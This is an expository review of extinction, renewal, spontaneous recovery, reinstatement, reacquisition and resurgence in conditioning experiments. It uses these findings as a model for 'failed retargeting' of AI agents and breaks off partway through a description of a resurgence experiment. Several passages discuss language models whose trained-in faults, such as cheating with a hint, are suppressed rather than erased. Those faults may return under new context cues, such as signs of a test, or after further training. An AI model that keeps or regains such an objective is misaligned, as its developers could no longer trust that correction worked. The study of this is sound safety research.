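# Extinction, Renewal and Spontaneous Recovery as a Model of Failed Retargeting

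## Conditioning, extinction and the retraining of agents

In the psychology of learning, extinction is the decline of a learned behavior when the outcome that supported it no longer comes. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops, and after some days it hardly presses at all. The word also refers to the procedure of withholding the outcome. Exposure therapy for phobias works similarly, in that the patient repeatedly meets the feared object without being harmed and the fear subsides. But extinguished behavior often comes back, and experimenters have studied its return since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs in the early twentieth century.

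Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, made an extinguished response return in sixteen hungry rats. They used two kinds of chamber that differed in wall pattern, floor and smell. Each rat began in one of them, chamber A, where it could press a lever for food pellets in five daily half-hour sessions. The first press after a varying interval, averaging 30 seconds, earned a pellet. The rats then spent four daily sessions in the other chamber, B, where pressing earned nothing, and they largely stopped. On the last day, each rat spent ten minutes in each chamber with the lever but no pellets, some starting in A and others in B. The rats pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B, and every rat pressed more in A.

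The test offered no food, so the rats cannot have relearned the response during it. Their pressing in A must have drawn on what they had learned in the first week. Psychologists call this return of the response renewal. It is less clear why moving back to A caused it, because the rats had received food there and had also never gone through extinction there.

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They train an agent to do one thing, decide that they want something else, and train it further until the old behavior no longer shows. The old behavior, or the aim behind it, may be gone, or it may return when conditions change, as the lever pressing did. A century of animal experiments may help to predict which will happen, but the comparison may not hold, because neural networks differ from rats and retraining usually does more than withhold a reward.

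### Cue, outcome and response

In Pavlovian conditioning, also called classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. In *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) give the example of a rat that hears a tone before each electric shock and begins to freeze at the tone. The tone is the cue (textbooks say "conditioned stimulus"), the shock is the outcome ("unconditioned stimulus") and the freezing is the response. The shock comes whatever the rat does. In extinction, the experimenter repeatedly plays the tone without the shock, and the freezing gradually declines.

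In instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's own behavior, as when a rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet. An outcome that makes a behavior more frequent is a reinforcer. Cues can also matter here, but their role is to signal when the behavior will produce the outcome. For example, if pressing produces food only while a tone is on, the tone signals when to press but does not bring food by itself. For extinction, the experimenter leaves the lever in place and stops the food.

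The lever-pressing case is instrumental conditioning, which is closer to how an artificial agent learns from reward. But much of the theory of extinction came from Pavlovian experiments, so both kinds matter for the comparison. Anselme and Güntürkün see important differences between the two in brain mechanisms and psychological processes, but strong parallels in the resulting behavior.

In extinction, the animal can still respond, but the old outcome no longer follows the cue or the response. This differs from forgetting, in which a behavior weakens because time passes without its use, and from punishment, which adds something unpleasant.

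The chambers in the opening case were contexts, the backgrounds in which learning happens. Experimenters usually build a context out of several features. For an experiment on lever pressing, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave one chamber white lines on its panels, red lights, background noise and a scent of flowers, and gave the other clear panels, white lights, no added noise and a scent of citrus. Psychologists also count the passage of time as a context, and internal states such as hunger. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, complain that the literature's definitions of context are vague and competing. A broad definition is convenient, but if almost anything may count as context, a change of context can explain almost any return of an extinguished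 behavior after the fact. For a language model, a program that continues text, the nearest equivalent is whatever surrounds the task in the input, including the standing instructions, the format, the apparent date, or signs that the exchange is a test.

### What an animal has learned and what it does

An experimenter who counts lever presses measures performance and has to infer learning from it. That inference can be wrong, because a rat that has just eaten its fill may ignore a lever that it knows how to use. Psychologists use the term latent learning for knowledge that an animal picks up without reward, such as the layout of a maze, and shows only later. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes it as speeding up learning about a newly introduced reward. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in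 humans* points out that people's scores during training also mix what they have learned with how well they express it.

So a response rate of zero at the end of extinction could mean that the original learning has disappeared, or that it is intact and further learning holds the response back in that place and at that time. Bouton's *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* (2002) takes the latter view and compares an extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. A shout of "Fire!" calls for one reaction in a movie theater and another in a shooting gallery, and hearers who know both meanings use the setting to choose between them. On this account, the lever in the opening case had come to mean both "food" and "no food", and the chamber determined which meaning governed the rat's behavior.

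If an extinguished response returns without any new training, some of the original learning must have survived. A test in which the response does not return is less informative, because it shows only that those conditions did not bring the response out.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

Two rats may press a lever at the same rate for different reasons. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits by whether the animal acts with the outcome in memory. A goal-directed action rests on an association between the response and its outcome. The rat has learned that pressing produces pellets, and it presses because it wants pellets. A habit rests on an association between the situation and the response, so the chamber or the lever triggers pressing without the rat needing to remember the pellet.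 The idea of this second kind of association goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal has just made there.

Watching the rat press does not reveal which kind of association is at work. Experimenters use outcome devaluation, which runs as follows.

1. The rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
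2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food less attractive. One method pairs it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes sickness, so that the rat acquires an aversion to the taste. A control group receives the same food and the same injection on separate days, and acquires no such aversion.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now brings no food.

If the rats with the aversion press less than the control rats, their pressing was goal-directed, since only the value of the food has changed for them. If they press just as much, it was a habit. The last step has to run without food. Otherwise a rat could press, taste the food it now dislikes and learn to stop pressing, and the experimenter would be measuring new learning.

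A gentler method lets the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compares how much the same mice press on two days, once after 45 minutes of free access to the flavor of liquid food they had worked for and once after 45 minutes with a different flavor. Because the mice are fed before both tests, general fullness cannot explain a difference between the days.

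The test identifies a habit by the absence of a change in behavior, but behavior will also stay the same if the devaluation failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The evaluation of devaluation* to experiments in which people eat a snack until they tire of it and then keep working for more. The participants know that nobody will make them eat what they earn. Some may want it for later, or may think that earning more counts as doing well. Their behavior would then be goal-directed, but it would be classified as habitual. A drop in the group's average liking for the snack does not rule this out, because the drop can come from a few people for whom the procedure worked. Experimenters can address the problem by checking that the outcome has lost its value for each participant.

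Extinction changes what a response produces, whereas devaluation changes how much the animal values the outcome and leaves the relation between response and outcome intact. The two are easy to confuse because both end with an animal pressing an unrewarded lever.

### Reward, policy and further training

Reinforcement learning took its name from the psychology of conditioning, and the standard textbook is Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training changes the policy so as to increase the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all later rewards up to the end of the task:

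G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

Here t is the current step and T is the last one. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right choice if it leads to states with large rewards later.

*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (Khamassi and Humphries, 2012) describes a counterpart in these algorithms to the distinction between actions and habits. A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each state and corrects it whenever the result is better or worse than expected. A model-based agent also stores which state each action leads to, and calculates an action's value from its likely consequences. If the pellet loses its value while the lever is out of reach, the model-based agent stops pressing at once because it predicts that pressing will produce a pellet that is now worthless. The model-free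 agent still holds the old value for pressing, and continues until enough presses with worse results than expected have lowered that value.

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy consists of probabilities that a neural network computes from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller or narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the parameters to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the adjustment makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No one has to supply a correct answer, but retraining is limited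 because a response that the model never produces during training never receives a score.

Retargeting means changing what a trained agent pursues by training it further. The reward is part of the training procedure, so rewriting it changes the agent only through the adjustments that follow, and those depend on which situations occur in training. An agent's objective is better understood as the result its behavior tends to bring about across many situations, including some where its usual route to that result is blocked.

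Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to fetch red crates. Its developers then retrain it in a single hall, rewarding it only for blue crates, until it fetches blue crates every time. It may now pursue blue crates everywhere, or it may have learned to pursue blue crates in places like the hall and red crates elsewhere. Both policies earn full reward in the hall, so the developers cannot tell from the training score which one the robot has learned. They are in the same position as an experimenter who has seen a rat stop pressing in chamber B but has not yet returned it to chamber A.

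### Suppression, erasure and failed retargeting

Suppression stops a behavior from being expressed, while erasure removes what produced it. Training may do both, weakening the basis of a behavior and suppressing what is left, so an observer who sees only that the behavior has stopped cannot tell how much of each took place.

Researchers who work on language models have begun to measure both whether training suppresses a fault and whether the fault later returns. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) starts with models deliberately trained to have a fault, such as cheating on a problem by using a hint in the prompt. It then tests ways of training the fault out, including supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason to the answer without the hint, reinforcement learning, and a form of "unlearning" that reverses the usual adjustment to make unwanted responses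 less probable. The evaluation measures how much the fault has diminished immediately afterwards, how much it re-emerges after additional training, and whether the model has kept its general abilities. General abilities are included because training that damaged a model badly enough would also stop it from cheating.

The additional training in that evaluation takes two forms. In the first, the model trains again on the kind of data that produced the fault. If the fault returns, that result is hard to interpret by itself, because such data would teach the fault even to a model that had never had it. A better test is whether the retrained model learns the fault faster than a model that never had it. If erasure is complete, it should not. In the second form, the model trains on reasoning problems intended to improve its abilities. If the fault returns after that, it is better evidence that the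 fault was suppressed rather than erased, as long as the reasoning data do not themselves encourage it.

Failed retargeting is retraining after which the old behavior or objective later returns, perhaps in a different context, after further training, or under some other condition the developers did not try. Retraining that never removed the old behavior is a simpler failure, which an ordinary test at the end of training would catch.

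An old behavior can return without the old objective. Suppose the robot is back in its old warehouse, where someone has moved the red crates. If it drives to the shelf where they used to stand and lifts whatever is there, it has recovered a routine, whereas finding a new way to the crates would show that the old objective is back. To tell these apart, developers would have to change where the crates are or what they are worth, as in a devaluation test, because counting how often the old behavior occurs would not be enough.

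## Renewal, the return of extinguished behavior in another context

The sixteen rats that pressed the lever again in chamber A had both returned to the place of training and left chamber B, the place of extinction. If the return to A is necessary, an extinguished behavior should not recur while the animal stays out of the original setting, but if leaving B is enough, the behavior may recur almost anywhere else.

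### Three designs and what they rule out

Experimenters vary the contexts used for training, extinction and testing, and name each design with three letters in that order. In ABA renewal, the animal learns in context A, undergoes extinction in B and responds again when returned to A. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third context. In AAB renewal, training and extinction share one context and the test takes place in another. Experimenters usually compare responding in the renewal context with responding in the extinction context, and many experiments test the same animal in both.

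ABA renewal rules out complete erasure, but it does not show why the response came back. Context A might excite the animal because food or shock has occurred there. ABC renewal rules out that explanation, since the animal never goes back to A. For a retrained agent, the equivalent of ABC would be use in a setting that resembles neither round of its training.

AAB renewal is the hardest of the three to explain away. If a rat treated the lever in A and the lever in B as two different things, extinction in B would not affect its response to the lever in A, which would explain why it presses again in A. But in the AAB design, training and extinction both involve the lever in A, so this account gives no reason for the rat to press more in B. If it does press more there, its training has carried over to B better than its extinction has.

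### Conditioned fear

In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported both ABA and ABC renewal of rats' fear of a signal for shock, according to *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning*. *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, by Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, describes a 1983 experiment by Bouton and King. Rats heard a tone paired with shock in chamber A until the tone reliably frightened them. A frightened rat stops what it is doing, so the experimenters measured fear by how much the tone suppressed the rat's behavior. One group then heard the tone without shock in A, another heard it without shock in B, an equally familiar chamber, and the remaining rats had no extinction. Fear of the tone was the same in A and B throughout extinction.

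Finally, all the rats heard the tone in A. Those that had extinction in A showed very little fear, while those that had it in B showed a great deal. On the first test trial, the rats that had extinction in B were as afraid as rats that had never had extinction. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) cites the same 1983 paper for a different conclusion, that renewed responding stays below the level of animals without extinction. The two accounts may refer to different trials. If renewed responding does stay below that level, then part of the effect of extinction carries over to other places or does not depend on place at all.

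Bouton and King also checked several simpler explanations. Fear of chamber A itself could have added to any remaining fear of the tone, but they detected no fear of the chamber at the time of the test. If the rats had learned to fear only the combination of tone and chamber A, the tone should have frightened them less when they first heard it in B, but it did not. Chamber B might also have become a signal of safety, so that the rats attributed the absence of shock to the chamber and learned nothing new about the tone. To test this, the experimenters had also paired a light with shock, and they later showed the light alone in B to all three groups. If B signaled safety, the rats that had undergone extinction with the tone there should have lost their fear of the light faster, but the groups did not differ.

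More extinction training does not seem to prevent ABA renewal of fear. Tamai and Nakajima (2000), in *Renewal of Formerly Conditioned Fear in Rats after Extensive Extinction Training*, gave rats 24 pairings of tone and shock, and then presented the tone alone in another context. The fear had disappeared by the 32nd presentation. Some rats received 72 presentations in total and others 112, and fear returned equally in both groups when they heard the tone in the original context. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* cites ABA and ABC renewal after more than 160 extinction trials. The original learning does not have to be recent either, since the rats in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* still showed robust ABA renewal when extinction began 27 days after conditioning.

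Nelson and colleagues used a video game to look for the same effect in people. Players clicked a mouse to fire torpedoes at a spaceship, and learned to stop clicking when a colored sensor warned of attacks that would drain their power. The contexts were fictitious galaxies. After extinction in a second galaxy, players stopped clicking again when the sensor came on in the first one. In another experiment, they did so in a third, neutral galaxy. The experimenters tested whether the extinction galaxy had itself become a signal of safety and found that it had not.

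### Lever pressing, avoidance and the pattern of responding

Before 2011, experimenters had often found ABA renewal of instrumental behavior, but they had little evidence for ABC renewal and had failed several times to find AAB renewal. Bouton and colleagues found all three in their lever-pressing study. Sixteen rats that had gone through both training and extinction in context A pressed 67 percent more in context B, where they had never had a lever. In an ABC experiment, 15 of 16 rats pressed more in the third chamber than in the extinction chamber. These effects were much smaller than the tenfold increase in the ABA group, but tripling the number of extinction sessions did not measurably weaken the AAB effect.

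ABA renewal may be strong because rats expect food in A. To test this, Bouton and colleagues gave one group four extra half-hour stays in A, without the lever or food, for every extinction session in B. These stays should have weakened the expectation. But the rats renewed their pressing as strongly as a group without the extra stays, and all 32 rats in the two groups pressed more in A than in B. So keeping an animal in the old setting without its reward may do little to prevent renewal if the animal cannot perform the old behavior there.

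An animal that successfully avoids a shock has little opportunity to notice that the danger has gone. In *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021) trained 48 rats in boxes with two compartments. A tone or a noise came on for up to 15 seconds before a shock. If the rat crossed to the other compartment in time, the sound stopped and the shock did not come. During extinction, the sounds came without shock, and crossing no longer turned them off.

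Each rat learned about both sounds, but underwent extinction with the tone in one context and with the noise in another. Each test context was therefore the extinction context for only one of the sounds, so a general fear of one of the boxes could not produce the result. The rats averaged 4.3 crossings when they heard a sound outside its extinction context and 3.2 when they heard it inside. This modest difference was about the same size in the ABA, ABC and AAB groups.

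Most of these experiments measure only the number of responses, so an increase could mean that the old behavior has returned or just that a change of place makes animals more active. Benavides and colleagues trained six rats in a chamber with five levers, of which only the middle one produced condensed milk. The rats pressed mainly that lever, and their other presses were often on a neighboring one. During extinction in another context, they pressed less and spread their presses more evenly. When they returned to the original context, still without milk, most favored the middle lever again. The ranking of the levers in the first test session correlated significantly with the ranking at the end of training for four of the six rats, and with the ranking at the end of extinction for only one.

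In a second experiment, with six other rats, any lever could produce milk, and each rat developed its own pattern. Five of the six returned to their own favorite lever in the first test session. The whole pattern of responding can therefore return, including details the experimenters never required. But response rates in the first experiment were only 5 to 25 percent of those in training, and correlations over five levers are crude.

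### How dependable renewal is

The usual ranking of renewal designs is ABA, then ABC, then AAB. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 earlier studies of learning with food or drug rewards. All 15 that tested ABA renewal found it. All nine that tested ABC also found it, although one found it for sucrose but not alcohol. Five of the eleven that tested AAB found it.

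Khoo and colleagues trained rats to learn that one sound signaled a delivery of alcohol or, in a separate experiment, sugar water. They counted how often each rat entered the fluid port during the sound and subtracted its entries just before the sound. The table shows their results beside those for lever pressing.

| Rats that responded more outside the extinction context | ABA | ABC | AAB |
|---|---|---|---|
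| Bouton and colleagues, pressing a lever for food | 48 of 48 | 15 of 16 | 43 of 48 |
| Khoo and colleagues, entering a port for alcohol or sugar water | 19 of 23 | 15 of 23 | 6 of 23 |

In the port experiments, the ABC effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069), and Khoo and colleagues estimate that it is a quarter to a third the size of the ABA effect. AAB renewal did not occur, and the alcohol-trained rats responded significantly less in the new context than in the extinction context.

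Differences in procedure may explain some of the disagreement. Khoo and colleagues point out that the rats in the lever-pressing study had received a few pellets in every chamber before training, so they had some reason to expect food in B. Their own rats had visited the other chambers but never received anything there. The amount of training may also matter. Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton, in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization*, found that the strength of renewal depends heavily on how much training the rats had, whether they were trained in several contexts, and how similar the contexts are.

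People vary more than these rats do. *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* (Lissek, Klass and Tegenthoff, 2020) reports that only 45 to 65 percent of participants typically show renewal in tasks without fear. In the study's task, participants played a doctor predicting which foods would give a patient a stomach ache. Some foods caused one in the first restaurant and later stopped causing one in another. When participants then judged the same foods in the original restaurant, without being told whether they were right, some went back to their first answer and others kept the new one.

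Both answers are reasonable, and people tend to stick to one. Lissek and colleagues cite a study of 47 people who did the task twice, a week apart. About 64 percent showed renewal both times and 23 percent showed it neither time, so a group average can hide the difference between people who use the context and people who ignore it. But the habit is not fixed for everyone. When Lissek and colleagues displayed the restaurant alone for three seconds before each food appeared, about a third of their participants showed more renewal than without the display.

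### What can serve as a context

Internal states produced by drugs and hormones have served as contexts. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues describe rats whose fear was extinguished under a tranquilizer and returned when they were tested without the drug. They also describe an extinguished avoidance response that returned after an injection of a stress hormone. The injection had no effect if the experimenters had suppressed the rats' own release of the hormone during training, which suggests that the hormone had been part of the original context.

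Recent events can also be a context. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* reports an experiment in which, after extinction, a signal was sometimes followed by food again and sometimes not. The animals responded strongly on trials that followed a pairing with food and weakly on trials that followed the signal alone. Bouton also treats time as a context, which would make spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a delay, a kind of renewal.

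An animal could use many features of a situation as context, and it would help to know in advance which ones it will use. Peschken and colleagues compared two, location and screen color. Seven pigeons moved freely around a large cross-shaped arena whose arms differed in lighting and in the shape shown on a big monitor. On small touchscreens near the floor, they learned to peck one of two pictures for food. Extinction took place in a different arm, with a different background color on the touchscreen. For the test, the experimenters restored either the original location or the original screen color, but not both.

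Restoring the color of the small screen brought back 14 responses on average, while restoring the location brought back 7, even though the location surrounded the bird continuously and so fits most definitions of context better. The experimenters then repeated the procedure, but during extinction they showed the new color only while the bird started a trial. When the pictures came up, the screen was white, as in training. Restoring the color in this version produced no renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn what counts as context by the same rules that govern other learning, including how closely a feature coincides with the events that matter.

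The experiment shows that physical size and constancy do not determine which feature will control behavior. It provides weaker support for the stronger conclusion that anything can become a context through learning. Every bird did the second version last, and renewal had been declining with repetition, so some of the drop may come from practice. Pigeons also tend to notice local details more than wider surroundings, and the experimenters did not directly measure how noticeable each feature was. Most plausibly, the environment supplies the differences between situations, and the animal's history determines which of them it uses. An experimenter who lists the differences between two chambers may therefore miss the one that matters to the animal.

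### First learning and second learning

An animal in context C, where it has had neither training nor extinction, often behaves as if the training still applied. This renewal away from the original context would be puzzling if all learning depended equally on where it took place. Bouton's explanation is that what an animal learns first about a signal or an action carries over to new contexts fairly easily, while what it learns second depends much more on the context where it was learned.

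Bouton and King found both halves of this pattern. Moving the rats from A to B after conditioning did not reduce their fear, but moving them from B to A after extinction brought it back. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* describes a similar result with drugs. Crombag and Shaham gave rats a mixture of heroin and cocaine for pressing a lever for 10 sessions, followed by 20 sessions of extinction. During extinction, rats moved to a new context pressed as much as rats that stayed in the original one. When the moved rats returned to the original context, their pressing recovered to roughly its level at the start of extinction.

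In these experiments, extinction is always the second thing an animal learns about a signal, and it teaches the animal that something will not happen. Either fact could explain why extinction depends on context. Nelson and colleagues cite experiments that separate the two by making the second thing learned a simple positive association. That association also depended on context, so the order of learning seems to matter more than its content. Other kinds of second learning fit this view. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, rats that have stopped seeking a reward because it came with a shock in context B start again in context A. Bouton reports that when a goal-directed action becomes a habit in a second context, even that habit transfers poorly to a third.

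The asymmetry is important for retargeting because new objectives are always learned second. If it held for artificial agents, they would default to the old objective in unfamiliar settings and follow the new one mainly in settings that resemble retraining.

Even in animals, however, first learning does not always transfer fully. In the lever-pressing study, rats that moved to B for extinction pressed less there than rats that stayed in A, so some of the original training did not carry over. The players in Nelson and colleagues' game also reacted less to the sensor when they first changed galaxies. The asymmetry is therefore a matter of degree. The lever-pressing rats still showed AAB renewal, which means that the move to B weakened extinction more than it weakened the training.

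Khoo and colleagues' alcohol-trained rats are a more serious exception, because they responded less in the new context than in the extinction context. Khoo and colleagues suggest that the original learning may not have carried over to a chamber the rats had seen only once, many sessions before. They also say the result may be due to chance, although they saw a similar drop in an unpublished experiment with a different task.

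## Return with time, re-exposure and retraining

An extinguished behavior can also return in the place where it was extinguished, because time has passed, the old outcome has reappeared, the original training has resumed, or the reward for a replacement behavior has stopped. Psychologists name these effects separately, but a single test can mix them. Suppose a rat receives a shock a day after extinction and then freezes when it hears the old tone. The delay, the shock or both may have brought the fear back, and the experimenter needs comparison rats to find out which.

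### Spontaneous recovery

Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery, the return of a response with time alone, in dogs that salivated at a signal for food. He presented the signal without food until the dogs stopped salivating, but when he tried it again after a delay, some of the salivation returned. He concluded that extinction inhibits the original learning without erasing it (Quirk and Mueller, 2008).

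In 2002, Gregory Quirk measured the time course of fear's return in rats. As *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the experiment, the rats underwent fear conditioning and extinction in a single context. Separate groups then spent between 0 and 14 days in their home cages, without exposure to the experimental stimuli, before being tested. Rats showed more fear after longer delays. The control group had the same training and extinction but no delay. Because each delay had its own group, earlier tests at shorter delays could not affect the results at longer ones.

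*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* compared each rat's behavior with its own earlier behavior. Rats that had learned to fear a chamber went through half an hour of extinction. A test the next day showed whether the extinction had lasted overnight, and the rats took a second test 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later. Here too, the suppression of fear was temporary.

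People show spontaneous recovery in tasks that don't involve fear. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe an earlier experiment in which students clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles in a video game. The students clicked more than 100 times a minute while clicking worked and fewer than 20 times a minute by the end of extinction. After a 48-hour break they clicked more than 40 times a minute, a clear but partial recovery.

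*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 articles. Most of the experiments waited about 24 hours before testing for recovery. The reviewers think this delay may produce the strongest effects, though nobody has properly established how the length of the delay matters in people. They did not calculate an average effect size because nearly every study had added a treatment, such as a drug or a change in sleep, and too few measured recovery alone.

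There are two main explanations of why a delay should matter. Bouton views spontaneous recovery as a kind of renewal, with time as the context. The other explanation is that extinction learning fades faster than the original learning. Rajagopal and Polk (2024) modeled this unequal fading in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*. In their simulation, the link between a cue and fear is stable, while the link between a context and the safety learned there decays exponentially between trials, so the fear outweighs the safety after a long enough delay. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* includes a similar model, in which the inhibition produced by extinction decays. Such models reproduce the rising curve in Quirk's data, but unequal fading is one of their assumptions, so the fit is weak evidence that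 fading is the cause.

A better test is to remind the animal of extinction. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* describes experiments by Cody Brooks and Bouton in which a brief cue appeared at various times during extinction. When the experimenters presented the cue again just before a delayed test, less of the response recovered. The extinction learning must therefore have survived the delay in some form. The same kind of reminder also reduces renewal, which supports the idea that both effects come from a failure to retrieve extinction. But a partly faded memory might also respond to a reminder, so these experiments don't rule out some fading. Anderson and colleagues still regard the mechanism of spontaneous recovery as less clear than that of the other forms of return.

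If spontaneous recovery depends on fading, storing a retrained neural network for a year should make no difference, because its parameters do not change without training. But if recovery depends on time as a context, the old behavior could return when something in the input indicates that a year has passed.

An extinguished response does not always recover with time. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, found little or no spontaneous recovery in rats when extinction followed conditioning within an hour. They propose that extinction so soon after learning may work differently and may undo some of what the rat has learned.

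### Reinstatement

Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the outcome occurs again without the cue. Pavlov had reported it by 1927, and Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth published experiments on it in 1975. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* describes the usual procedure for fear. After conditioning and extinction with a tone, a rat receives a few shocks without the tone, often in a separate session. When it hears the tone again, often 24 hours later, it is afraid.

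The tone was absent during the later shocks, so the rat cannot have learned from them that the tone predicts shock. But the test comes after a delay, and a delay alone can bring some fear back. The experiment therefore needs a control group that waits just as long without receiving the shocks.

Bouton and his colleagues found that shocks reinstated rats' extinguished fear of a tone only if the rats received them in the same context in which they later heard the tone. Rats shocked elsewhere did not regain their fear, which suggests that the shocks did not simply make rats more fearful in general. Bouton concludes that a rat learns to expect shock in the place where it was shocked, and that this expectation triggers the old fear of the tone. In support of this, the experimenters could predict the strength of reinstatement from a separate measure of how much the rats feared the context.

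Fear of the place was far more likely to increase fear of an extinguished signal than of one that had never undergone extinction, so it probably does not just add to whatever fear of the tone remains. Extinguished signals seem especially sensitive to what the animal expects in its surroundings, which fits Bouton's comparison of such a signal to an ambiguous word.

*Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* credits Westbrook and colleagues with finding an exception to Bouton's rule about the place of the shocks. During extinction, the rat can come to associate the tone with the chamber where it hears it. If later shocks make that chamber dangerous, they can reinstate fear of the tone even when the rat is tested somewhere else, because the rat now associates the tone with a dangerous place.

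The extinction procedure also affects how much fear returns. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports an experiment in which rats learned that a tone ended in a half-second, 0.8-milliamp shock. Some rats then had ordinary extinction, while others had the shock phased out through gradual changes in its intensity. Later shocks reinstated less fear in the second group. The experiment also included a control group to measure how much fear recovered with time alone.

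Reinstatement occurs with rewards as well as with fear. Lever pressing returns after extinction when the experimenter delivers the old reward again, and learning about the context contributes here too.

### Rapid and slow reacquisition

If the experimenter pairs the cue with the outcome again, the response will return whether or not any of the original learning survived extinction, so the useful measure is how fast it returns. In rapid reacquisition, an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it would learn the response for the first time. Pavlov also noticed this, according to Santini (2001).

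The speed of retraining after extinction has to be compared with the speed of learning in animals for which the relation between cue and outcome is new. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* describes a 1992 experiment by Napier and colleagues on rabbits that learned to blink at a signal. Rabbits that had been through conditioning and extinction relearned the blink significantly faster than rabbits learned to blink at a novel signal. The procedure also let the experimenters rule out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the source of the advantage.

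Animals may relearn a response faster than they first learned it partly because they already know the apparatus and the routine. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, nine mice were blinking on only 5 percent of trials within three extinction sessions. When training resumed, all of them were blinking on more than half of the trials within one to three sessions, faster than they had first learned to do so. This general experience could account for some of the gain. The ideal comparison is with untrained animals that have spent as much time in the apparatus and lack only the training in question.

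*Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* compared rats relearning an extinguished fear with rats that had no earlier conditioning. The first group learned to fear a chamber where they received a 0.75-milliamp shock on each of two days, and then had either 2 or 12 extinction sessions. After another shock, they froze more than rats that had just been conditioned for the first time, even if they had been through 12 extinction sessions.

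Fear that has already recovered by the time of the new shock can look like rapid relearning. To tell them apart, the experimenters ran another experiment in the same series, with six rats per group, and recorded freezing in the 30 seconds before and after the shock. Rats that had been through extinction learned faster than first-time learners, even after accounting for freezing before the shock. Spontaneous recovery would have appeared before the shock, so it does not explain the result.

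Reacquisition can also be slow. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* cites experiments on fear and taste aversion in which animals relearned an extinguished response significantly more slowly than they had originally learned it, especially after many extinction trials. Relearning was also slower in experiments with food when many extinction trials followed only a few conditioning trials. When people relearn how to compensate for a disturbance to their reaching movements, the strategies they apply deliberately come back faster, but the adjustment they make without noticing is weaker than it was the first time.

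These animals relearned more slowly than animals learning for the first time. If extinction had destroyed the original learning, they would have been back at the starting point and relearned at the same speed. In some of the experiments, other evidence also confirmed that the original learning had survived. Bouton's explanation is that the animals continue to retrieve what they learned in extinction, and this holds back the response while training resumes. Reacquisition was less slow when the experimenters moved the animals out of the extinction context.

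Bouton explains rapid reacquisition by treating recent events as a context. The original training consisted of repeated pairings of cue and outcome, so the first few new pairings restore its context and bring back the response. This suggests including occasional pairings during extinction, so that the animal also associates them with trials that have no outcome. In experiments, he and his colleagues followed the signal with food on one trial in eight during extinction. This weakened the response less than complete extinction did, but it slowed later reacquisition.

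If a retrained model is slow to relearn an old fault, that does not prove the fault is gone, because the retraining may still be suppressing it.

### Resurgence

Experimenters and therapists often try to get rid of a behavior by rewarding another one in its place. Resurgence is the return of the old behavior when the reward for the replacement stops or becomes much poorer. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe an experiment in which people earned points, exchangeable for money, by pressing a button on a screen. They pressed it more than 100 times a minute. When that button stopped giving points and another one started, people stopped pressing the first and came to press the second more than 100 times a minute. Then the second button stopped giving points too. People pressed it less and went back to the first button, at about 40 presses a minute, although it still earned them nothing.

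A return of this kind might have come from the passage of time. To separate the two effects, Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues had 80 students play a game in which they defended a coast from enemy planes. For 12 trials, clicking one key destroyed the planes. For the next 24, that key did nothing and a second key worked instead. Four groups of 20 students then had four short test trials, either immediately or after 48 hours, with the second key either still working or no longer working.

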